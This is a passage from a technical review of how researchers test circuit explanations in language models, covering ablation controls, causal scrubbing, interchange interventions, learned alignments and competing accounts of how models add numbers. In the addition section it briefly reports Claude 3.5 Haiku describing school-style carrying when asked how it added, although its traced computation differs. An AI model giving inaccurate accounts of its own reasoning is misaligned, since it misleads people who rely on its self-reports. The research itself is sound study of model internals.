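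Researchers have responded partly by running the same test in several ways. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studies how a model learns "off-by-one" addition from examples such as 1 + 1 = 3, repeats its main ablation with zeros, means and values specific to each prompt. In all three cases the model stopped adding the extra one and gave the ordinary sum every time. This agreement is reassuring, although the choice of reference value can make little difference when the effect is so complete. There is still no common standard. Barez and colleagues note that studies use different units and incompatible metrics, which makes their results hard to compare.

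### Random sets and fresh prompts

Even a score from a careful procedure means little without a comparison. If ablating 20 heads harms a model, those heads may matter for the task, or the model may just work less well with any 20 heads missing. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the circuit with random sets of the same size, both when removing the circuit and when keeping only the circuit. Ideally, the random heads also come from the same layers as the circuit's heads. Late heads can act on the answer more directly than early ones, so a difference between late heads and a random mixture could be due to their layers rather than the heads themselves.

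Gao and Gao (2026) use controls of this kind throughout *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied how models with three to four billion parameters pick up invented labels from examples in the prompt, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. They measured the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. In Qwen3-4B, ablating 20 heads that seem to look up matching examples lowered this difference by 0.74 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.95), which roughly halved the odds of the right label. Ablating 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by only 0.02.

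The pair had also identified heads that seem to record what kind of sentence each label follows, but ablating six of them had no more effect than ablating six random heads, so this test gives no evidence that those six matter more than neighbouring heads. Ablating random heads can also change the score. Ablating 24 heads that work against the most recent label raised it by 1.39, and ablating 24 random ones raised it by 0.22, so some of the first effect may have nothing to do with the heads' supposed role. Controls can even reveal that a test is faulty. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text as reference values, their circuit did no better than a random set of heads or no heads at all.

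Researchers also need to test components on prompts they did not use to select them. If they rank hundreds of heads on one sample of prompts and keep the top 20, they will include some that ranked high by luck, and testing on the same prompts will make those heads look more important than they are. Gao and Gao chose heads using one sample of prompts and reported results from another. *CircuitKIT* also repeats the search on three resamples of the data and reports how much the resulting circuits overlap.

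### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such comparisons into formal statistical tests and applied the tests to six circuits. Two were synthetic circuits compiled with Tracr, and four were circuits that researchers had found in trained models. Those four were the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, a later paper's simplified version of the greater-than circuit in the same model, an induction circuit in a two-layer model, and a four-layer model's "docstring" circuit, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

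Three of the tests set an ideal standard:

| Test | What a circuit must do to pass | Trained circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Outscore the full model on about half the prompts | None |
| Independence | When removed, leave a model whose scores are unrelated to the original ones | Induction |
| Minimality | Contain no connection that matters as little as a random extra one | Induction, docstring |

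Both synthetic circuits passed all three.

The team counted a circuit as equivalent to the model if it outscored the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. The Mary-and-John circuit came closest at 24%, followed by docstring at 10%, greater-than at 7% and induction at 3%. These circuits were worse than the model on most prompts.

To test minimality, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the path's connections, and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this at least a thousand times to measure how much a presumably useless connection matters. A circuit fails if even one of its own connections looks no more important than the random ones. The Mary-and-John circuit failed this test, though it had passed the minimality test of Wang and colleagues. The new test removes connections from an otherwise intact circuit, so a backup head's connections can easily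 look useless while the name movers are still working. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the Mary-and-John circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

Two of the passes are weakly supported. The main results list the docstring circuit as minimal, but in the appendix it fails the minimality test, and fewer than half its connections stand out from random ones. The induction circuit passed the independence test because the test detected no relationship between the two sets of scores, but the dataset had only 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the test misses a real relationship.

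Two further tests only require a circuit to do better than random ones, and the trained circuits did much better on these. The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random sets could also include parts of the circuit, this still held for every circuit except docstring.

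Oddly, in the removal test, ablating either the Mary-and-John circuit or the greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This happened when the replacement values came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

The synthetic circuits did better largely because they come from compiled models, which contain a known program and little else. In the model that calculates the proportion of x's, one of the two attention layers and one of the two MLPs are unused, so ablating them doesn't change the output. The circuit therefore matches the model's output exactly by design, and the team counted the two as equivalent without running the test. Training doesn't isolate a behaviour in this way. It produces backup components, heads that work against the answer, and many components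 that each contribute a little, and a circuit that leaves these out will usually score below the full model. Model size may also matter, since the induction and docstring circuits, the only trained ones to pass any of the ideal tests, come from small models with no MLPs.

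## How do they test the explanation of what the components do?

Researchers can identify the right components of a circuit and still be wrong about what they do, as happened with the hedging explanation of head 10.7. Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions are two general methods for testing the explanation.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) checks whether a network ignores everything that an explanation treats as irrelevant. Suppose a small network reads three numbers and should answer yes if the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis, written as a graph, is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the two results. Under this hypothesis, the third number and another component, C, don't affect the answer.

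If this is right, A's output for a first number of 5 should be interchangeable with its output for 8, since both are greater than 3. The procedure makes every swap of this kind at once, working back from the answer. One round might go as follows:

1. Pick a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). The right answer is yes.
2. Pick another input for which D should give the same result, say (1, 9, 2).
3. A should find that 1 is not greater than 3, so pick another first number of which that is true, say 2. Compute A's output from it, with the second and third numbers taken from a random input.
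4. B should find that 9 is greater than 3, so pick another such number, say 7, and compute B's output in the same way.
5. Take C's output from a random input.
6. Feed all three outputs into D and compare the network's answer with the right answer for the reference input.

Nothing that reaches D now comes from (5, 6, 7), but if the hypothesis is correct, the network should still answer yes. The researchers repeat this many times, measure the average loss, and rescale it so that 100% is the loss of the untouched network and 0% is the loss when the right answers are shuffled.

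The Redwood team first applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. They thought that two of its heads check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing ones, while a third checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. The score was 88% when the hypothesis also specified where the first two heads get their information, 84% when it specified this for the third head instead, and 72% when it specified this for all three. A more detailed hypothesis has more chances to fail because it permits more swaps. In the last case, up to 51 different inputs contribute to a single answer. A high score for a vague explanation may mean less than a lower score for a precise one.

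The second test was on induction heads, the best-known circuit in language models, in a two-layer model. The textbook match-and-copy account recovered only 35% of the performance on web text where induction often helps. The score rose to 86% after the team revised the account to let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and added several routes through the first layer.

Causal scrubbing can also pass a wrong explanation. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't distinguish a component that detects one from a component that detects the other. A hypothesis may also score too well because it leaves out components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers. With continuous quantities, the method can fail a correct explanation, because it swaps only values that match exactly, not ones that are close.

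Few researchers have taken up the method. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, suggested in a later comment that this is partly because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, in Shlegeris's view because they are bad. Its "mediocre" results on the Mary-and-John circuit helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Shlegeris doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. Another commenter replied that the method has had decent success on tiny models, including one that does modular addition.

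### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing swaps activations in ways that should not change the network's answer if the explanation is right. An interchange intervention can also test swaps that should change the answer. The researcher writes the explanation as a short program, changes one of the program's variables, and makes the matching change in the network.

A standard toy task uses two pairs of items. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. The proposed program has three steps: check whether the first pair matches, check whether the second pair matches, and compare the two results. To test whether a network stores the result of the first check, a researcher could use the inputs AA BC and DE FF:

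1. Run the program on AA BC. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no.
2. Replace the result of the first check with its value for DE FF, where the first pair doesn't match. Now neither check finds a match, so the program answers yes.
3. Run the network on DE FF and save the activations that supposedly hold the result of the first check.
4. Run the network on AA BC with those activations pasted in, and see whether it also answers yes.

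The last two steps are ordinary activation patching. What the program adds is a prediction of the exact answer for every swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of swaps for which the prediction is right:

IIA = (swaps after which network and program agree) ÷ (all swaps tried)

On a yes-or-no task like this one, an explanation with nothing to it can still score about 50%.

The theory behind the method is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the condition that a network L and a program H must meet:

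τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i))

Here τ translates the network's activations into values of the program's variables, and ω translates a change to the network into a change to the program. Changing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as making the matching change in the program. If this holds for every change being considered, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. An IIA below 100% means the match is at best approximate.

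The score is an average over whichever swaps the researcher chose. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that changing the swaps changes the claim. If each variable has a 10% chance of being swapped, the test is mild, and at 50% it is much more severe. Asiaee also gives a formula for how many swaps a reliable estimate needs. To be within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to fix in advance a number of swaps n such that

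n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Estimating the score to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 swaps. A researcher who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good needs a stricter method.

### Learned alignments

An interchange intervention requires a guess about where the network stores each variable. In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for the matching task, the result of the first check is spread over two neurons. One computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative values with zero. Both neurons output zero if the items are equal, but neither is enough alone because each also outputs zero for half of the unequal pairs.

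Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Early work on causal abstraction relied on people to choose which parts of the network to test, and a poor choice can miss structure that is there, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*. An earlier team led by Geiger introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the location instead. The researcher decides how many dimensions each variable gets. The method then uses gradient descent on many example swaps to search for a rotation of a layer's activations. With the right rotation, swapping those dimensions and rotating back makes the network give the program's answers. The researcher then measures IIA on new swaps.

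In a network trained on the matching task, no group of neurons corresponded directly to the program's variables, but rotating a hidden layer revealed them. Researchers have since used linear maps of this kind to find variables in language models for tasks such as arithmetic and factual recall.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. Showing that requires an alignment that gives each variable its own separate part of the network. A learned alignment does this only after the map has rearranged the activations, and how much rearranging is allowed matters a great deal.

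### Can a flexible map fit anything?

Geiger and colleagues describe a network that shows the danger. It checks whether the first pair matches and, separately, works out the final answer in a single step, without ever checking the second pair on its own. But the second pair matches exactly when the final answer agrees with the first check, so a suitable map can combine these two values into a "second check" that researchers can even manipulate. The network then satisfies the definition for a program that includes this second check, even though intuitively the network doesn't perform it.

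Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. If the map can be any reversible function, then under five conditions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The conditions are that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
- each layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
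- each layer can produce any output if given the right activations;
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network gives the right answers.

The second and third conditions matter most. Because the activations identify the input, an unrestricted map can in effect look up the algorithm's answer after a swap and select activations that produce it. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

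This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and tested whether language models track the order of the names in Mary-and-John sentences. They got an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In a model with 410 million parameters, which only started to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps, the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout training. On the matching task, flexible maps reached over 80% on an untrained network. Earlier research had found that the variables were easier to locate in the first layer than in the third, but this difference disappeared with flexible maps.

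One response is to allow only linear maps. The theorem does not cover them, and in the 410-million-parameter model their score rose roughly as the model's own performance did. But Sutter and colleagues have no formal argument that linear maps are the right choice, and there is evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

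Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute what follows from it. They think a network may well implement a program in this minimal sense without the program being a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network does on new inputs, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's answers on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices with the currency changed.

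An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. The flexible map's IIA was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, but not when new sentences used familiar names. Researchers therefore need to test a learned alignment on inputs that differ in kind from the training examples, and to run the same procedure on an untrained network for comparison. If the untrained network scores as well, the result is little evidence of what the trained one learned.

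### Four accounts of addition

Addition is a good case for comparing explanations because the right answers are certain and several teams have studied how language models compute them. The teams reached very different explanations.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied Llama3-8B in most detail, and also Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Using activation patching, they found a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four basic operations. In the MLPs of the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for correct answers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Many neurons together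 raise the logit of the correct number, though none identifies it alone.

The team sorted neurons into types with a program that compared the prompts that activated each neuron most strongly with the prompts that fit a rule, such as "the first number is even". If the overlap exceeded 60%, the neuron counted as following the rule, and 91% of the important neurons followed at least one. The team then tested the labels by ablation. Removing all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by 29% on average, from a baseline of 95%, and reduced accuracy on other prompts by less. Removing neurons whose rules fit a particular prompt also did much more harm than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't.

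The labels therefore predict which prompts the model will get worse at, which a faithfulness score can't show. They predict the model's mistakes less well. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, although the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models add using a single algorithm. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. All three models represent a number by its position along a line and on several circles, which together form a kind of helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The one that repeats every 10 works like a clock face for the last digit, so 6, 36 and 96 share a position on it.

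On such a clock, adding means turning the hand. To add 59 to 36, start at 6 and move on 9 places, which ends at 5, the last digit of 95. The circle of 100 gives the position of the whole sum in the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J does this in four steps:

1. It represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
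3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits for the answer.

To test the first step, they fitted the helix's nine terms to GPT-J's activations. They then gave the model a sum with the wrong first number and pasted in what the formula predicts for the right one. The pasted vector came from the explanation, not from a recording of the model, so the experiment tests the explanation quite directly. The table shows how much the logit of the right answer rose, at the best layer for each method:

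| What replaced the activations at the first number | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The model's real activations for the right number | 8.34 |
| The fitted helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine main directions of variation in the activations | 6.13 |
| A polynomial | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. The helix works less well outside addition and subtraction. It did worse than the nine main directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

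The evidence for the third step is weaker. The natural way to combine two positions on a circle is a trigonometric identity such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the model. They showed that these layers take in helices for the two numbers and output a helix for the sum, but not how the layers turn the inputs into the output. They also say that a model may use this method alongside others, and that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

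In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked where and when the calculation happens. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, on sums of three numbers. For about the first half of the layers, they kept each token from receiving information about the others by replacing its activations with an average over problems that had the same token in that position. The token therefore still represented its own number. They then let the last token attend to the others for only two layers, after which it received no more information from them.

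The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right, so it doesn't need to add the first two numbers at an earlier token and pass the subtotal along. The figure was lower for problems with two numbers, at 85% for addition and 71% for multiplication, so some of the work for these probably happens earlier or at other tokens. The experiment doesn't show what the model does with the numbers once they reach the last token. Khan and colleagues later had AI agents explain ten components of this circuit, and the agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the main way the numbers reach the last token.

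The fourth account is of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) uses attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another, to trace how the model adds 36 and 59. Two paths run in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the answer, somewhere in the nineties. The other works out that the last digit is 5, using features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Together they give 95. Replacing the features for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9 shifted the output to match. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, as taught in school.

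### Do these accounts conflict?

The choice of model explains less of the disagreement than it might seem to, because the two groups studied some of the same models. Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and so did Kantamneni and Tegmark, though with different prompts and ranges of numbers.

The results of Mamidanna and colleagues are compatible with either account. They found that in Llama-3-8B, the last token needs information from the other tokens at layers 15 and 16, counting from zero. This agrees well with the results of Nikankin and colleagues, who used a different method and could read the answer from the last token's activations from layer 16 onwards.

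Heuristics and helices also overlap more than the papers' titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J respond in regular cycles as the two numbers, or their sum, increase. A neuron whose response peaks at every tenth sum reads one of the circles, but it also fits a rule such as "the result ends in 5", which makes it a heuristic. One of the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly resembles the circle of 10, and the other resembles the line or the circle of 100. This resemblance is only suggestive, because Anthropic's model may not represent numbers as GPT-J does.

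The two accounts conflict over how the pieces combine, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Nikankin and colleagues argue that the heuristics have no particular order and that each adds a little support for certain answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the model first builds a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it.

An experiment on GPT-J could test whether layers 14 to 18 apply one general method or a patchwork of rules. Researchers would ablate all the neurons of one heuristic type in those layers, then measure how accurately the model still forms the helix for the sum, for every pair of numbers. Accuracy should fall fairly evenly across all pairs if the layers apply a general method, but mainly for the pairs that fit the missing rule if they contain a patchwork. The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues give some support to the patchwork, since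 performance fell most on prompts that matched the ablated heuristic. However, the researchers measured only the final answers, so damage to the later layers, which read out the sum, could have produced the same pattern.

An interchange intervention would test the other half of the proposed algorithm. After layer 18, researchers could move the sum's position on the circle of 10 forward by three places without changing anything else. If the later layers read the answer from the helix, 42 should become 45 and 81 should become 84, and the same shift should occur for sums that weren't used to fit the helix. If many neurons still respond directly to the original two numbers, they should continue to push the output toward the old answer, and the change should work for some sums and fail for others.

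## How can a circuit pass its tests and still be wrong?

A circuit can score well on the tests described so far and still be wrong, because the tests mostly measure how the model's answers change, and quite different mechanisms can produce the same changes. Researchers first found several of the problems below in the Mary-and-John circuit, probably because so many people have checked it.

### Components that cover for each other

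Ablating components one at a time works well if each contributes independently, but often they don't. Suppose the logit difference is 4 when components A and B both work and 0 when both are ablated. In an OR-like combination, either component alone is enough for the full 4. In an AND-like combination, the model needs both. A researcher can start from the working model and ablate components, or start with both ablated and restore them. The numbers are invented:

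| Intervention | Change if OR-like | Change if AND-like |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A only | 0 | −4 |
| Ablate B only | 0 | −4 |
| Ablate both | −4 | −4 |
| Restore A only | +4 | 0 |
| Restore B only | +4 | 0 |
| Restore both | +4 | +4 |

Ablating two components one at a time makes both look useless when either is enough to produce the effect (the OR-like case), and makes each look responsible for the whole effect when both are needed (the AND-like case). Restoring them one at a time reverses these errors. Running both kinds of test detects either combination, but in a model with hundreds of heads, the scores for individual heads still don't show which ones combine with which.

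The name movers and their backups work roughly like an OR gate, except that the backups do little until the name movers are removed. Philosophers call this preemption. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Whole layers of a language model can also compensate when an earlier layer is ablated, a form of self-repair known as the Hydra effect.

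Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed that the standard patching score for a component combines the component's own effect and its interactions with other components. In the Mary-and-John circuit, the score therefore misses some heads and overstates the importance of others. The obvious fixes, such as adjusting the formula or patching larger units, also have problems.

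*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, proposes a remedy called pinning. The researchers patch one group of heads while holding some later heads at their original values, so that the later heads cannot compensate. Without pinning, the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. With pinning, averaged over many choices of which heads to hold fixed, the name movers had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60. This matches the roles that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand.

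Usually nobody knows in advance which heads back each other up, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many to test one by one. The team therefore built JuntaLearner, a search that patches groups of heads at once and learns which heads to include. It favours heads whose groups do the most damage when patched. The groups start large, so a head and its backup are likely to be patched together, and then shrink so the search can separate useful heads from useless ones.

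The team tested the search on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives averages over all 15 combinations of task and model, with extra weight on small circuits. The last column shows the damage to the task in question minus the average damage to other tasks.

| Method | Damage when removed | Faithfulness | Damage specific to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
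| JuntaLearner, one group of settings per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching heads one at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

JuntaLearner's gain over patching single heads is small, and it may be overstated because the team chose the method's settings using these same scores. But JuntaLearner also beat single-component patching on a public benchmark where the team ran it once without tuning. Starting with large groups helped on all three models. Pinning, which had corrected the ranking of the name movers, lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama when the team used it in the search. The clearest advantage is speed on the largest model, where the search took about 15 minutes on its slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head.

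### Effects through a pathway the model doesn't use

To find where a model stores a piece of information, researchers often patch a single direction in a component's activations and leave the rest alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the answer through a pathway that is normally inactive. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number x it receives:

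hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Suppose a researcher patches from a run on 5 into a run on 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used the variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one, while the third unit still holds 1. Because the output matches the run on 5, the researcher can appear to have found and replaced the stored input.

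A realistic case comes from GPT-2 small, where the layer 8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for directions that carry the position of the repeated name, one in the MLP's neurons and one in the residual stream just after layer 8. They then patched each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much the logit difference fell. A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average after patching.

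| What the team patched | Fall, MLP neurons | Fall, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP's activation space are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later. In the residual stream, the team counted a direction as disconnected if it has no effect on the three name movers.

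Patching the whole MLP slightly raised the model's confidence in the right name, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the MLP carries the position signal. In the residual stream, by contrast, removing the disconnected part made little difference. After replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, the team even found a direction in the MLP with a stronger effect.

The same thing happens with facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, patching one direction in an MLP can make the model get a fact wrong, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappears without the disconnected part of that direction. This may explain why a popular method for editing facts works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

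Makelov and colleagues propose running the comparisons in the table before claiming that a direction represents something. They also consider the residual stream a safer place to look, because everything that earlier layers contribute at that position has to pass through it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the check can also rule out a genuine direction. They applied it to the third unit of the toy network, which carries the input. Patching that unit's value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5, but after they removed the disconnected part of the unit's direction, the output was only 1.8.

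That result depends on the length of the vector used for patching. Removing part of a direction leaves a shorter vector, and Wu and colleagues patched with it at that length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length one, and rescaling the vector to that length brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction then passes as well, because a network with a single output has only one direction in its hidden layer that can affect that output. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and looks better than the genuine one. The check therefore doesn't distinguish the two directions in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels there are somewhat artificial, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions.

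Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference. Several components often share a signal, they argue, so a patch to one component that removes nearly half of the signal matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

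The dispute is partly about terminology. Wu and colleagues regard a pathway that patching can activate as an interesting fact about the network. The MLP could also contain two versions of the signal that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues doubt this because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. Patching the whole MLP is the more relevant test for claims about how the model handles ordinary sentences, and it gives little support to the direction the search found.

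### Many explanations for one network

Even perfect scores may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can do this in several ways, such as:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the team could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that always gave the right answer with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such labelings, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

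The team also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that might store their variables. They found 159 ways to assign variables to neurons that gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. Unlike the results with flexible alignment maps, these did not need a learned transformation of the activations.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network to compute more functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because this left less spare capacity.

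These counts probably overstate how many distinct explanations exist, since the same algorithm in a different group of neurons counts as a new explanation. Networks this small also differ greatly from language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to language models, but think anyone who expects it to disappear at scale should show why. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

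In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria based on causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts it leaves out. Researchers could also test an explanation in many different ways, or accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps control it. Accepting several may be enough for someone who wants to change what a model does, but it doesn't settle which algorithm the model runs.

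### Circuits that fail on other prompts

The greater-than circuit showed that a circuit may work less well on new kinds of prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied this more systematically in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote seven variants of the Mary-and-John prompts, including ones with three people, an extra sentence, or labels such as "Person X" instead of names. For each variant, an automated search ranked the model's connections by estimated importance, and the top 5% became the circuit.

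The team then tested each circuit on variants that differed from its own in one respect, which gave seven pairs of variants in each of three models. A circuit failed to transfer if its faithfulness on the new variant fell short of that variant's own circuit by more than chance could explain. Of the 21 pairs, 3 transferred in both directions, 14 in only one direction, and 4 in neither. One-way transfer may simply mean that one mechanism includes the other. The four pairs that failed both ways are stronger evidence of different mechanisms:

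| Model | Circuit from | Tested on | Faithfulness | Faithfulness of that variant's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names | Letters | 56% | 83% |
| | Letters | Names | 60% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | Letters | 78% | 92% |
| | Letters | Names | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Names | Letters | 76% | 84% |
| | Letters | Names | 66% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three people | Extra sentence | 91% | 98% |
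| | Extra sentence | Three people | 73% | 98% |

Some of these failures may come from the search rather than the model. In GPT-2 small, the search found one circuit using sentences that mention the giver first. That circuit scored 85% on the full set of prompts with names, while the circuit found on the full set scored 73%. It also scored 77% on letters, close to the 83% of the circuit found on letters. The search had therefore missed a better circuit for names, and one set of connections can handle both variants fairly well. But a slower search that ablates each connection directly also produced GPT-2 circuits that transferred poorly. Its circuit for names scored 62% on letters, where the letters circuit scored 90%. Its circuit for letters scored 65% on names, where the names circuit scored 94%.

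The overlap between circuits is also hard to interpret. In pairs that failed both ways, the two circuits shared 30% to 48% of their combined connections. But two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's prompts shared only 58%. Rai and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues, who found several circuits with little overlap for the same task, so different connections need not mean the model treats the prompts differently.

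A circuit can also combine two mechanisms without its faithfulness score showing it. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with prompts that list the object in each lettered box and stop just before naming what one box contains. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition scored −17% on the box prompts, and the circuit for boxes scored 12% on addition. A circuit found using an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 92% on addition and 70% on boxes, and nearly all its connections were in at least one of the separate circuits.

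To address this, the team groups prompts by which connections matter for each one, then searches for a circuit in each group. Across the four tasks they studied, seven pairs of variants had failed to transfer in either direction, and the grouping largely separated the variants in all seven. But the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants for only four of these pairs, compared with two for random groups. The team also set the number of groups itself. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, the method's groups were not consistently better than random ones.

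### Scores that come from a limited sample

All these scores are estimates from a finite number of prompts, and researchers often check the results and change the tests as they go. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, aims to give reliable error margins even then. It starts by stating exactly which average the score is meant to estimate:

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

Here X is a prompt from a stated population, I is an intervention from another stated population, Y is a score between 0 and 1, and E is the average over both. For activation patching, Y is the share of the original behaviour that a patch restores. If g is the logit difference, then

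Y = (g(patched) − g(altered prompt)) ÷ (g(original prompt) − g(altered prompt))

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1.

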